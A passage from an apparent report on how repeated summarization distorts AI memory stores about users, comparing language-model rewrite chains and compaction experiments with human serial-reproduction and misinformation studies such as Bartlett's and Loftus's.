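In the coin-flip experiment, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next hundred, and software used that prediction to simulate ten more flips. Most chains ended close to all heads or all tails, and Zhu and Griffiths took this pattern to be the model's prior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, pointed out that a model with no prior would produce the same pattern, which they call a "false prior". If the model repeats the proportion it sees, predicting 30 heads out of 100 after 3 out of 10, random variation in the simulated flips eventually produces ten heads or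 ten tails, and after that the proportion can't change.

The test varies the starting value. A chain that has reached a prior should end in the same place from any start, whereas a chain of simple repetition that starts at 3 heads out of 10 should end at all heads 30% of the time. GPT-4 itself was not retested, but GPT-4o mini matched the repetition pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended near a fair coin from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B also ended in the same place each time. On life expectancy, every model converged regardless of the start.

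The test can show that a chain has not reached a prior, but passing it doesn't prove that it has. GPT-4o always ended at nearly all heads, wherever it started. Cui and Yu attribute this to the model never predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only outcome where a chain could get stuck, rather than to a prior that coins always land heads.

Something similar could happen to hedges in a memory store. Suppose each pass keeps the word "mildly" 95% of the time and never adds it to a claim that lacks it. About 60% of the hedges would remain after ten passes and 36% after twenty. The stored claims would become steadily more confident without any influence from a prior. Starting chains from different claims could help show whether a prior is involved. If the model's prior is a mild preference, a chain that begins with "loves tea" should weaken the claim, whereas one-way loss of hedges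 would never weaken it.

Chains of text can also violate the theorem's conditions. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence up to 50 times. When the software always chose the most likely next word, the chains usually settled into a fixed sentence or a short loop. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". A loop like this breaks the theorem's condition against fixed cycles, and the starting sentence can determine which loop a chain enters. The loop preserves the meaning, however, and in a memory store it would amount to copying. When the software chose words partly at random, the chains kept producing new sentences for longer.

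Movement toward the rewriter's assumptions may not be steady either. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that one property of the language rose for three generations before falling. However, they were retraining models on the models' own output, which is a different process from rewriting notes.

Even if a chain settles in the same place from every start, that place may not be a prior in the strict sense. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) ran chains in which a model repeatedly fills in one detail of a description given all the others. They note that the model's answers generally don't match any single consistent set of beliefs, partly because the order of the details in the prompt can change the answer. As long as every answer keeps some chance of appearing, the chain still has exactly one long-run distribution,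 which Choi and colleagues describe as a compromise among the model's separate answers. This distribution generally differs from what the model produces when it writes the whole description at once. A model's description of a typical user, written without any record, is therefore only an approximate guide to where a chain of rewrites would end.

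## What happens when people retell and remember

Psychologists ran chains of rewriting with people long before anyone ran them with language models. They used serial reproduction, often with stories. Each person read the previous person's version and wrote it down from memory. Xu and Griffiths later used the same method with drawings of fish. If the Bayesian account of chains is right, the errors should favor what the retellers already assumed. The oldest of these experiments predate that account by about ninety years, so nobody designed them to confirm it.

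### Bartlett's ghost story

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran the best-known chains in the 1910s and described them in his book *Remembering* (1932). The most famous used "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Two young men are hunting seals when a war party in canoes invites them along, and one of them goes. During the fighting the warriors say he is wounded, but he feels nothing and decides that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett picked the tale because its events don't obviously follow from one another, and he wanted to see how educated English readers would handle that.

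Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, reconstructs the procedure. Each participant read the text twice at normal speed and wrote it out 15 to 30 minutes later. In one chain, the "something black" became "a black thing" that rushed out of the man's mouth, and two versions later "a great black thing" that flew out. In the fourth version his soul "fled black from his mouth". After that the soul lost its color and became a spirit, and in the ninth version the man just died. The black thing was the strangest detail in the story, and it disappeared even though each version was a fairly reasonable reading of the one before it.

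Other chains changed in similar ways. Proper names and titles tended to disappear. Stories gained explanatory links and often a moral, while arguments shrank to a bare statement of conventional opinion. Bartlett called it *rationalization* when people explained a puzzling detail in familiar terms. In one chain of drawings, an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl became a black cat after one participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing and later participants took the curve for a tail.

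Bartlett also compared Indian and English participants, and found that the two groups' versions developed different characteristics. This fits the idea that the final version in a chain depends on who does the rewriting. But Bartlett mostly published examples with commentary and few counts, so it's hard to know how typical the examples were.

In another experiment, 20 people looked at pictures of five military men and answered questions about them half an hour later, then again over the following weeks. They sometimes gave one man a detail that belonged to another, and about twice as often they added a detail that none of the five had. Some of Bartlett's questions suggested false details, so the ratio might differ without them. When a face reminded people of the stock British drawing of a common soldier, their memory of it tended to become more like the drawing. Mixing up details between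 men is like merging two facts about a user, while adding new details or remembering a face as more like the drawing is closer to filling a gap from a model's prior.

### Levelling, sharpening and assimilation

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman adapted the method in the 1940s to study rumors. One person described a picture aloud to a second, who described it to a third, and so on. Allport and Postman grouped the changes into three types. In *levelling*, the account gets shorter and simpler. In *sharpening*, the tellers emphasize certain details. In *assimilation*, they change details to fit what they expect.

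Levelling mostly removes details. Sharpening makes some of the remaining details more prominent, and it can result from loss alone. For example, if a memory store omits that an engineer knits, the engineer's army career stands out more. Assimilation distorts details in a particular direction, toward what the person retelling them expects.

Allport and Postman's best-known picture shows a white man with a razor in his hand and a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the experiments, retellers moved the razor to the Black man's hand. Each experiment was a chain of retellings, so a bias that most retellers never show can still affect most chains. In a chain of six retellings, for example, a one-in-nine chance of the switch each time would produce it in about half of all chains, provided nobody switched it back.

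### Did Bartlett's results hold up?

Much of the later debate concerns Bartlett's second method, *repeated reproduction*, in which the same person writes out the story several times at growing intervals. Most of the important changes appeared in the first version, which set the pattern for the rest. In 1955, the psychologist Harry Kay tried to correct such errors by rereading the original aloud after each attempt, over six sessions. According to Wagoner, each new version still stayed remarkably close to the participant's first.

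Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson argued in 1967 that Bartlett's participants might not have misremembered anything. Bartlett hadn't stressed accuracy, so perhaps they knowingly made things up to fill the gaps. Gauld and Stephenson told their own participants to write down only what they were sure they remembered. They found few errors, and fewer still among the more conscientious participants. They concluded that this "to some extent" undermined the theory that people reconstruct the past when they remember it.

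Wagoner objects that the test was too easy. Participants wrote the story down immediately after hearing it, and Gauld and Stephenson counted only extreme departures from the text. They ignored omissions, wrong place names and changed words, such as "boats" for "canoes". More than half of Bartlett's participants had made that change by their second attempt. Bartlett replied in an unpublished paper that he had never said literal recall was impossible, only that it "requires special constricting conditions".

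Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed Bartlett's procedure closely and tested people after 15 minutes, a week and six months. They described their study as the first successful replication, although Wagoner lists earlier ones that he thinks psychologists had forgotten. As time passed, people forgot more of the story and distorted a growing proportion of what they did write. At long delays they also added new statements. Whether participants had strict or lenient instructions seemed to make a difference to the first attempt, but made none a week later. Bartlett's basic finding therefore holds, and lenient instructions don't explain it.

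Many textbooks credit Bartlett with the stronger claim that remembering is always inaccurate, but Ost and Costall show in *Misremembering Bartlett* that his own book contradicts it. Bartlett described a Swazi herdsman who could recall the exact details of past cattle deals, and a woman who remembered two of the names in the ghost story ten years after reading it. Ost and Costall trace the exaggeration to Bartlett's own summaries of his work, which often left out the qualifications. Later writers relied on those summaries, and the claim has changed little since. In the terms used for memory stores, the first summary was biased, largely because it dropped hedges, and the later ones copied it.

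How much people distort also depends on what they are remembering. In 1959 the psychologist Irving Paul filled in the missing links in "The War of the Ghosts" and found that people reproduced this version more accurately. They did better still with a story about secretaries. In a 1998 study, first-year students who repeatedly recalled their first days at university forgot little and made very few errors. Most notes about users are ordinary and clearly worded, so Bartlett's results probably overstate the risk for them. Facts that don't fit together, such as an army career and a love of knitting, are more like the story he used.

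### One person remembering, or many

Roediger and other colleagues later compared Bartlett's two methods directly in *Bartlett revisited* (2014). They used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that leave out an obvious one, in this case "sleep". People often recall the missing word as if it had been on the list.

The number of correct words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell sharply when each person passed their recalled list to the next. The number of false words was steady under both methods, so false words made up a growing share of the lists passed from person to person. For example, if the first person recalls ten correct words and one false one, and a later person recalls five correct words and the same false one, the false share rises from 9% to 17% without any new errors.

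The same could happen in a memory store. If true facts drop out and a false one stays, the store becomes less accurate overall even if later passes distort nothing. Forgetting could also explain part of the growing proportion of distorted material in Bergman and Roediger's study, as people lost what they had originally got right. It can't explain all of it, because people also added new statements.

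### Stereotypes late in the chain

In *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, Kashima (2000) passed a story along five-person chains. The story was about a man and a woman whose behavior partly fitted gender stereotypes and partly contradicted them. People early in the chains tended to reproduce more of the details that contradicted the stereotypes, but toward the end, the details that fitted them had survived better.

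This reversal shows that retention rates changed along the chain. If each person had kept a fixed share of each kind of detail, whichever kind was ahead after the first retelling would have stayed ahead. Perhaps an odd detail is memorable only while enough of the story remains to make it odd. An experiment with a single retelling would have given the wrong answer about which kind of detail better survives repeated retelling.

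Kashima and Kostopoulos (2004), in *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping*, found a similar reversal for positive details in stories about the participants' own group. Kashima, Lyons and Clark (2013), in *The maintenance of cultural stereotypes in the conversational retelling of narratives*, found that when people retold stories in conversation, unexpected details sometimes attracted more discussion, but this didn't make people more likely to pass them on.

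People retelling a story may favor stereotypes because they think this makes it easier for the listener to follow. In *Many mickles make a muckle*, Dallimore, Smith and colleagues removed that motive by not telling participants that anyone would use their answers. Participants learned six personality traits for each of 16 people, half of them women. At the start, every person had two stereotypically feminine traits, two masculine and two neutral. Each participant then tried to pick each person's six traits from a list of 48, and those choices became what the next participant studied. Each experiment had 16 chains of four participants.

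| Share of chosen traits | First person in the chain | Fourth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fit the stereotype | 31% | 39% |
| Experiment 1: contradict it | 36% | 36% |
| Experiment 2: fit the stereotype | 36% | 41% |
| Experiment 2: contradict it | 34% | 29% |

The first experiment gives only weak support. The share of stereotypical traits rose, but by the fourth person it was not reliably higher than the share of contrary ones. In the second experiment, Dallimore and colleagues put the people in teams with feminine-sounding names, such as "community outreach team", and the gap at the fourth person was statistically significant. Context that wasn't about any individual seems to have strengthened the bias, and "retired army engineer" could conceivably do the same in a user's notes.

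However, participants had to choose six traits for every face, including faces they had forgotten. A model rewriting notes does not have to supply missing details unless, for example, its template has a field for personality.

### Seeing the original again

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether going back to the source corrects distortion in messages passed from person to person. They ran 14 chains of eight people, half about nuclear power and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that were balanced overall between good and bad points, then wrote a message for the next person. Messages about nuclear power became more negative down the chain, but position made no significant difference in the food additive chains.

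After the fifth person, each chain split in two. In one branch, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message, while in the other, the sixth person also received the original articles. Rereading the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20%. In the nuclear chains, though, both branches were still more negative than the first message, and the difference between them was not significant. With only seven nuclear chains, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, the result suggests that rereading may help less than the earlier formula predicts, because people who have just read a gloomy summary may pick the gloomy parts out of a balanced source.

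Retelling doesn't always make stories darker. Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke collected 19,086 retellings for *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings* and found that people preserved how positive or negative a story was. When Kashima and Kostopoulos had participants retell stories about their own group, negative details soon dropped out. The direction in which a story's tone changes seems to depend on the subject and who is telling it, so we can't tell from these experiments whether notes about a user would become gloomier or more flattering.

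### Suggestions that people remember as observations

Memories can also change because of what someone hears afterwards, which psychologists call the *misinformation effect*. In an experiment reported in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978), 195 students watched 30 slides of a car accident. One slide showed a red Datsun stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. The question named the type of sign, and for about half the students it named the wrong one. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, they saw both versions of the slide and chose the one they remembered. Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the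 wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Loftus and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether the students had gone along with the questionnaire while still remembering what they had seen. At the end, they explained the purpose and asked people which sign they had seen and which sign the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 people who had received misleading information and chosen the wrong slide, only two got both answers right. This makes deliberate compliance less likely, but the questions were hard. Even among misled people who had chosen the right slide, only 31% answered both correctly.

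A wrong answer doesn't prove that the suggestion erased the original memory, because someone who never noticed the sign could also accept the questionnaire's version. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) concluded in *Misinformation and Memory* that this kind of acceptance plays a major role in typical experiments, damage to the original memory plays some role, and pure guessing plays little or none. A memory store can go wrong in both ways, replacing something the engineer said with "loves tea" or filling a blank with "has grandchildren." In the earlier test where researchers planted false details in an assistant's replies, the memory systems that stored those details behaved much like the students who accepted the questionnaire's suggestion.

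*Source Monitoring* (1993), by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, gives an influential explanation of why people take a suggestion for something they saw. *Source monitoring* means working out where a memory came from. On this account, memories don't usually come with a label for their source, so people judge it from other features. They tend to conclude that they witnessed an event if the memory includes sights, sounds and a sense of place, and that they inferred it if they remember the reasoning. A question that mentions a yield sign may lead someone to picture one, and they can later mistake that picture for a memory of the slide.

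People's own inferences can become memories in the same way. Some of Bartlett's participants first mentioned an interpretation only in their comments on the story. In later versions, they wrote it into the story in place of the original detail.

A model that rewrites notes has even less information than a person about where a memory came from. Suppose the engineer says "I've failed that course twice now," and the model infers discouragement and stores "Discouraged about the course." A person might at least remember having made that inference. At the next pass, the model has only the words of the note, so it can't tell whether the engineer said this or the model inferred it unless an earlier pass recorded where it came from.

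### How far the analogy goes

The biggest difference from human retelling is that a model doesn't have to remember the text it is rewriting. It has the full old summary while it writes the new one, and a summary doesn't fade if it sits untouched for six months. Names and numbers, which rarely survived more than a few retellings in Bartlett's chains, are easy for a model to copy. A model drops facts because of a length limit or because it treats them as unimportant. So the rates of loss and distortion in the human experiments can't serve as estimates for a memory store.

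The biases may also be weaker when people don't have to memorize the text. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared chains of three people retelling a story from memory with a task where people only decided whether to share a text. In the chains, negative details and details about threats gave a story an advantage, but disgusting details did not. In the sharing task, only negative details gave an advantage. Acerbi tentatively suggests that retelling from memory strengthens such biases. Summarizing falls between the two tasks, because the model has access to the text but still has to choose what to keep and how to word it.

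A memory store also combines features of Bartlett's two methods. The same model may do every rewrite, as in repeated reproduction, but it works only from the latest summary, as in serial reproduction. This combination could cause more distortion than either method. A person who recalls a list for the fourth time can still draw on having seen it, which may be why correct recall held steady in *Bartlett revisited*. And while the next person in a chain may not share the last person's peculiar assumption, a model that does every rewrite can apply the same assumption each time.

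Strict instructions may work better on a model than on people. They made no difference after a week in Bergman and Roediger's study, but a model can receive its instructions again with every rewrite and faces no delay. This is a guess based on how the systems work, and the human experiments can't confirm it.

Unlike people, software can also keep the original conversations word for word and label every note as stated or inferred. Both help only if the system uses them. Kay's participants kept hearing the original but still repeated their own versions, and Jagiello and Hills's participants corrected many details without clearly losing the negative slant. But those people had to compare the texts mostly in their heads, while a program can check a stored claim directly against the user's exact words.

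A memory or retelling can be checked for distortion only while the original still exists. Loftus and colleagues had kept the slides, so they could show that 59% of the misled students were wrong. Bartlett had every version of the story, so he could trace how the black thing that came out of a man's mouth became his soul and then his spirit. If an assistant keeps only its latest summary, the model and the company have nothing to compare it with, and the user can object only from memory.

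## Does the damage grow with each pass?

Researchers can have a language model rewrite a text repeatedly, save every version, and test each one with the same questions about the original. This shows when the damage happens as well as how large it is. If the first summary does most of the harm, an assistant that rewrites its notes every night for a year may distort them little more than one that wrote them once. But if every rewrite does as much harm as the first, the nightly rewriting causes most of the damage.

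The table shows three possible patterns, with invented figures for a record that starts with 100 facts.

| Facts still intact | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm in the first pass | 100 | 45 | 43 | 41 | 39 |
| Steady accumulation | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 |
| Accelerating accumulation | 100 | 98 | 92 | 78 | 51 |

In the steady pattern, each pass damages about 10% of the facts that are still intact. Starting from 100 facts, the first three passes damage about ten, nine and eight, although the risk to each intact fact stays the same. Comparisons between passes should therefore use the share of intact facts damaged rather than the count.

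Each pattern has a plausible cause. The first pass could do the most damage because it usually shortens the text most, turning whole conversations into a summary, while later passes start from text that is already short. Damage would grow steadily if every pass had the same small chance of dropping a word such as "mildly". It would accelerate if errors caused more errors, for example if later passes changed other facts to fit the label "traditional military man".

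Most experiments measure whether a model can still answer questions from the notes. A wrong answer can come from a missing fact or a false one, so these results usually count lost and distorted facts together.

### What a size limit makes unavoidable

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, approach the problem through rate-distortion theory, which studies how much error has to result from storing information in too little space. ("Distortion" in this theory means any error, including loss.) A model compresses everything it has read into a memory of at most B bits. Later someone asks a question Q, whose correct answer is Y. The best memory is the one that gives the lowest average error while still fitting into B bits. If B is smaller than the number of bits needed to answer the question, then

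P(error) ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N,

where N is the number of possible answers and H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone looks at the memory.

Suppose the engineer once mentioned a locker number that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,024. The uncertainty is 10 bits. If the memory has room for only 4 bits about the locker, the assistant will get the number wrong at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time, no matter how the summary is written. With 9 bits, the bound falls to zero, so it no longer limits how accurate the assistant could be.

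The proof starts from the fact that processing a text can't add information about the original, so an answer based on the memory carries at most B bits about the truth. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives a minimum error rate based on the number of missing bits. Answering from a real memory store is harder than the formula suggests, because the model writes the notes before the user asks a question and has to divide the available space among everything the user might ask.

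The bound applies to the final memory however many passes produced it, so it doesn't imply that damage grows with each pass. A chain of summaries that receives no new evidence can't recover lost information, but its later passes could in principle lose nothing more. Colaco and Lahjouji nevertheless predict that error will grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions when each summary overwrites the last, and stay flat when the system can go back to the original text.

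One experiment tested this with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model read a long document in chunks that contained twelve facts, and periodically compacted its working memory. In one condition, each new summary overwrote the memory. In the other, the system also archived every chunk and retrieved the relevant one when asked a question. With the archive, recall was about 0.95 however often the model compacted its memory. With overwriting alone, recall was between 0.33 and 0.56, and was lowest when compaction was most frequent.

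This supports keeping the originals, but it doesn't support the prediction of faster-than-linear growth. With overwriting, the error rate ranged from 44% to 67%, so the highest rate was only about 1.5 times the lowest. If growth were faster than linear, doubling the number of compactions would more than double the error, which is barely possible when the rate starts at 44%. Colaco and Lahjouji describe the summaries as losing roughly half the facts at every frequency, which seems more like a large early loss followed by a smaller decline. They offer the experiment as an illustration of how to measure repeated compaction, and twelve facts are too few to establish how the error grows.

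### How much the first summary loses

A larger experiment shows the early loss more clearly. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten long conversations between a software developer and an assistant, and extracted 1,146 test questions from them. In each cycle, a model summarized the text so far to about a sixth of its length, and the researchers added a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens on the same project. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered questions about the original conversation.

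Accuracy was 90.1% with the full original conversation, 43.2% after one summarization cycle and 36.8% after three. With no text at all it was 11.8%, presumably from guessing. If we subtract that 11.8% from each score, the first cycle preserved only 40% of the accuracy that the original conversation had added, while the next two each preserved, on average, about 89% of what was left.

| Type of fact | Questions | No text | After three cycles | Full conversation | Share preserved, guesses subtracted |
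|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the user wants the assistant to work | 184 | 31.8% | 62.0% | 91.1% | 51% |
| Corrections of the assistant's mistakes | 154 | 9.1% | 36.3% | 93.0% | 32% |
| Project facts and events | 808 | 7.7% | 31.5% | 89.3% | 29% |

The user's preferences survived best, partly because they are easy to guess. Corrections and project facts often depend on an exact name or value. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression discards such values and exceptions to general rules before it discards broad patterns.

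Each cycle in this experiment compressed the old material and surrounded the result with 60,000 tokens of new conversation, which could distract a small model. The first drop might have been smaller without the new text. The later drops might have been larger if the new conversations had been independent of the summaries. A model wrote each conversation with access to the latest summary, so the conversations could repeat surviving facts and help preserve them. Real users also repeat facts when they keep working on the same project.

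Dennis and colleagues compared the summaries with a method that extracts facts from all the conversations so far and trains a small add-on to the model on those facts. This method scored between 80% and 82% at every cycle. They attribute this result to the training, which may well help, but the method also used the original conversations each time, while each summary was written from only the previous summary and the newest conversation.

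*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested a coding agent, a system that carries out programming tasks over many steps, and found an even sharper first loss. The agent's first summary contained none of ten planted facts. Later, one of the agent's own file searches happened to turn up the facts again. The next two summaries included all ten, and then the facts disappeared again. If a user's remark about tea were lost in the same way, mentioning it again would preserve it for only a pass or two.

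### Chains with no size limit

Damage can also build up when nothing forces the model to shorten the text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news report about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. Over repeated translation through Thai, the figure of 50,000 survived, but the currency and the events changed. After ten round trips, the report described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. After a hundred, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation.

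How accuracy declined depended on the setup. In chains that mixed several languages and models, factual accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, was below 0.08 after ten rounds and ended at 0.04. When one model translated through French and nearly always chose the most likely next word, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. When models rephrased news articles in English, with instructions to preserve the full meaning, accuracy declined fairly steadily and had not clearly leveled off after 100 rounds.

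These models had seven to nine billion parameters and were well behind current ones, and translating through Thai is much harder than copying a note about tea, so the rates are a poor guide to memory products. Accuracy lasted longer when the models chose words less randomly, and when the prompt explicitly told them not to add, omit or change details. Those two findings may carry over. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), a study of models that repeatedly polish scientific abstracts, found that most edits came in the first few rounds, after which the text barely changed.

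### Sudden collapse

A store can also stay useful through dozens of passes and then lose most of its content in one. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "context collapse" and reports it in an agent that rewrote its whole file of advice after every task. After 60 steps, the file was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model shortened the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no file.

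This was a single case, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. But rare collapses could easily be mistaken for gradual decline. If each pass had a 1% chance of wiping out a store, about 45% of stores would have collapsed after 60 passes. The average across users would fall smoothly, even though each affected user lost everything in a single pass. *Agentic Context Engineering* proposes keeping advice as separate numbered items. A model drafts additions, and ordinary software merges them into the list, so no single rewrite can erase the existing items.

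### When more experience makes an agent worse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether the damage came from the rewriting itself or from poor source material. They used 19 ARC-AGI-style visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them.

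When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzle solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of rewriting them. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, using the same solutions, accuracy fell to about 53% after ten rounds through the puzzles, or roughly 190 updates. Repeated rewriting did no visible harm when the model had all the evidence each time. For user memories, this corresponds to summarizing all the raw conversations afresh instead of updating the previous summary.

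Nineteen puzzles are few, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory.

| | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After round 1 | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After round 10 | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The damage looks gradual or concentrated in the first round depending on which of the two columns we use. Average accuracy fell roughly steadily, by 3 points in the first round and another 17 over the next nine. But most of the puzzles that became completely unsolvable did so in the first round. Part of that early drop may be an artifact, because the researchers chose puzzles the model was able to solve, and a fresh set of ten runs without memory might also have missed some of the hardest.

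Over longer sequences, memory often helped at first and hurt later. Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full control over their own notes, including the ability to revise or delete any of them.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

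All four models declined from their best score, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score with no memory. These declines are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, and a later score will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. But luck can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished 10 points below their scores with no memory.

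That last comparison also helps separate loss from distortion. If the notes had only lost information, the agent would at worst perform as if it had no notes. An agent that does worse is presumably following bad advice. Distraction from long notes seems a less likely explanation, because accuracy changed by less than 4 points when Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens.

### Which part of an update does the damage?

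Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could see or do at each update, with the same puzzles in the same order.

| What each update allowed | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, with the old notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, with the old notes hidden | 70.0% |
| No notes, only the raw records of past attempts | 76.6% |

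The paper concludes that rewriting notes in place is the most damaging single step, but its figures suggest that seeing the old notes did about as much harm. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points, and hiding the old notes from a model that could only add notes gained 20.0. A model that can see an earlier mistake may repeat it in a new note, even if it never changes the old one. The remaining 6.6-point gap between hiding the old notes and using the raw records is the loss from summarizing each batch once.

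Raw records were also competitive with lessons in other tests. In simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with the raw records, and 58% to 85% with lessons, depending on which of four methods produced them. Results were more mixed in a set of app-based tasks, where two of the four models scored best with lessons.

These memories are general lessons about how to do a task, while most notes about users are particular facts. Much of the harm came from generalizing badly, when the model grouped unrelated puzzles together or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A fact like "lives in Lyon" can't go wrong in that way, so the rates probably don't apply to most notes about users. The risk seems more similar for notes that generalize about a person, such as "prefers short answers", which a model might derive from one request for no more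 than seven bullet points. The comparison of update methods should also be relevant to users' notes, because a model that revises a profile also sees its own earlier mistakes. Hiding the old notes would be harder, though, because the model can't replace the engineer's old address without seeing it.

### Chains built from personal conversations

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, come closest to testing user memories directly. They followed memories from long personal conversations through repeated extraction and consolidation, and counted two types of error: changes to when something happened and changes to its status, such as from planned to done. In one example, a woman aspires to set up a sports academy, but the memory describes her as "actively building" it.

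| Memories with the error | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma: wrong timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma: wrong status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen: wrong timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen: wrong status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The damage appears to accelerate. If each round had spoiled the same share of correct memories as the extraction did, fewer than 60% would be wrong by round 4 in every row. But Liu and Zhao caution that the trend is descriptive rather than causal, because the records and settings also changed between rounds. Later memories may draw on more sources, and a memory that combines more facts is more likely to contain an error. If each fact has a 15.8% chance of being wrong, a note that merges five has a 58% chance of containing at least one error, even if merging adds none. The figures are still worrying, because a user would receive the merged notes. They don't show drift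 in the strict sense, because the counts combine errors in all directions.

The main evidence against growing damage is older and comes from *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers applied the same update rule in a pure chain and checked 100 of the final summaries by hand. Fabricated facts made up 2.7% of the content, wrong relationships 3.2% and missing details 3.9%. They considered these error rates acceptable and argued that fears of errors spreading through the chain were overstated.

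Wang and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable for their setting, and GPT-3.5, which wrote the summaries, was far weaker than current models. But the conversations had only five short sessions, and each complete history fitted into about 4,000 tokens. The summaries could run to 20 sentences, so the model had to discard relatively little. The researchers also checked only the last session, so their results don't show how errors changed from one pass to the next. They measured errors as a share of what the summaries contained, so a fact that was dropped entirely would hardly affect the figure.

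Newer work has found chains that stay fairly stable over more passes. *Remember Before You're Asked* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that runs in cycles. In each cycle, a model writes questions the user might ask, checks whether the system can find the relevant notes, and merges, summarizes or demotes notes based on the results. Over 20 consecutive cycles on nine long conversations, the rate of unsupported content in the notes the model synthesized went from 26.6% to 24.7%. Retention of rare facts and the quality of answers each fell by 12% to 13%.

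The error rate was high, at about a quarter, but it didn't grow. Unlike a pure chain, the system never deletes a note, only lowers its rank in searches, and it links each summary to the notes it came from. In a smaller test on three conversations, answer scores rose through five cycles, then fell less than half a point by the eighth. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to too much merging, but a drop that small could be noise.

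Other studies report little damage per rewrite, but small losses can add up over a chain. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that most models kept 92% to 100% of their computed values after every rewrite in a data-analysis benchmark. A model that lost 8% of its values each time and never recomputed them would have 43% left after ten rewrites, compared with about 90% if it lost 1% each time. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) checks each update for missing or altered content. With this check, 8.08% of updates omitted something important, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% made one up. Even at 0.14%, about 40% of users would have at least one corrupted fact after a year of daily updates, assuming the errors are independent. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, judged these errors and may have missed subtle ones, such as a dropped "mildly".

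### Keeping the originals and rewriting less often

Most of the chains that held up best could return to earlier material. Colaco and Lahjouji's model retrieved the original chunks, GPT-5.4 reread all 19 solutions, and Lu and colleagues' system kept its old notes. A later pass can restore what a summary left out only if the source still exists. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a coding assistant that keeps a full archive and selects from it again at every request. In 70% of transitions between requests, the assistant brought back at least one passage that it had previously left out.

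An archive that keeps everything grows without limit, and the system has to find the right passage in it. This is easy when the question is about a specific fact, as in Colaco and Lahjouji's test, but harder when the relevant remark looks unrelated to the request. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a user asks for baking ideas, and the system retrieves their love of brownies but not their severe nut allergy, because the two came up in different conversations. Merging the two notes would solve this, so consolidation can prevent errors as well as cause them. The system also can't retrieve chats that the user has deleted.

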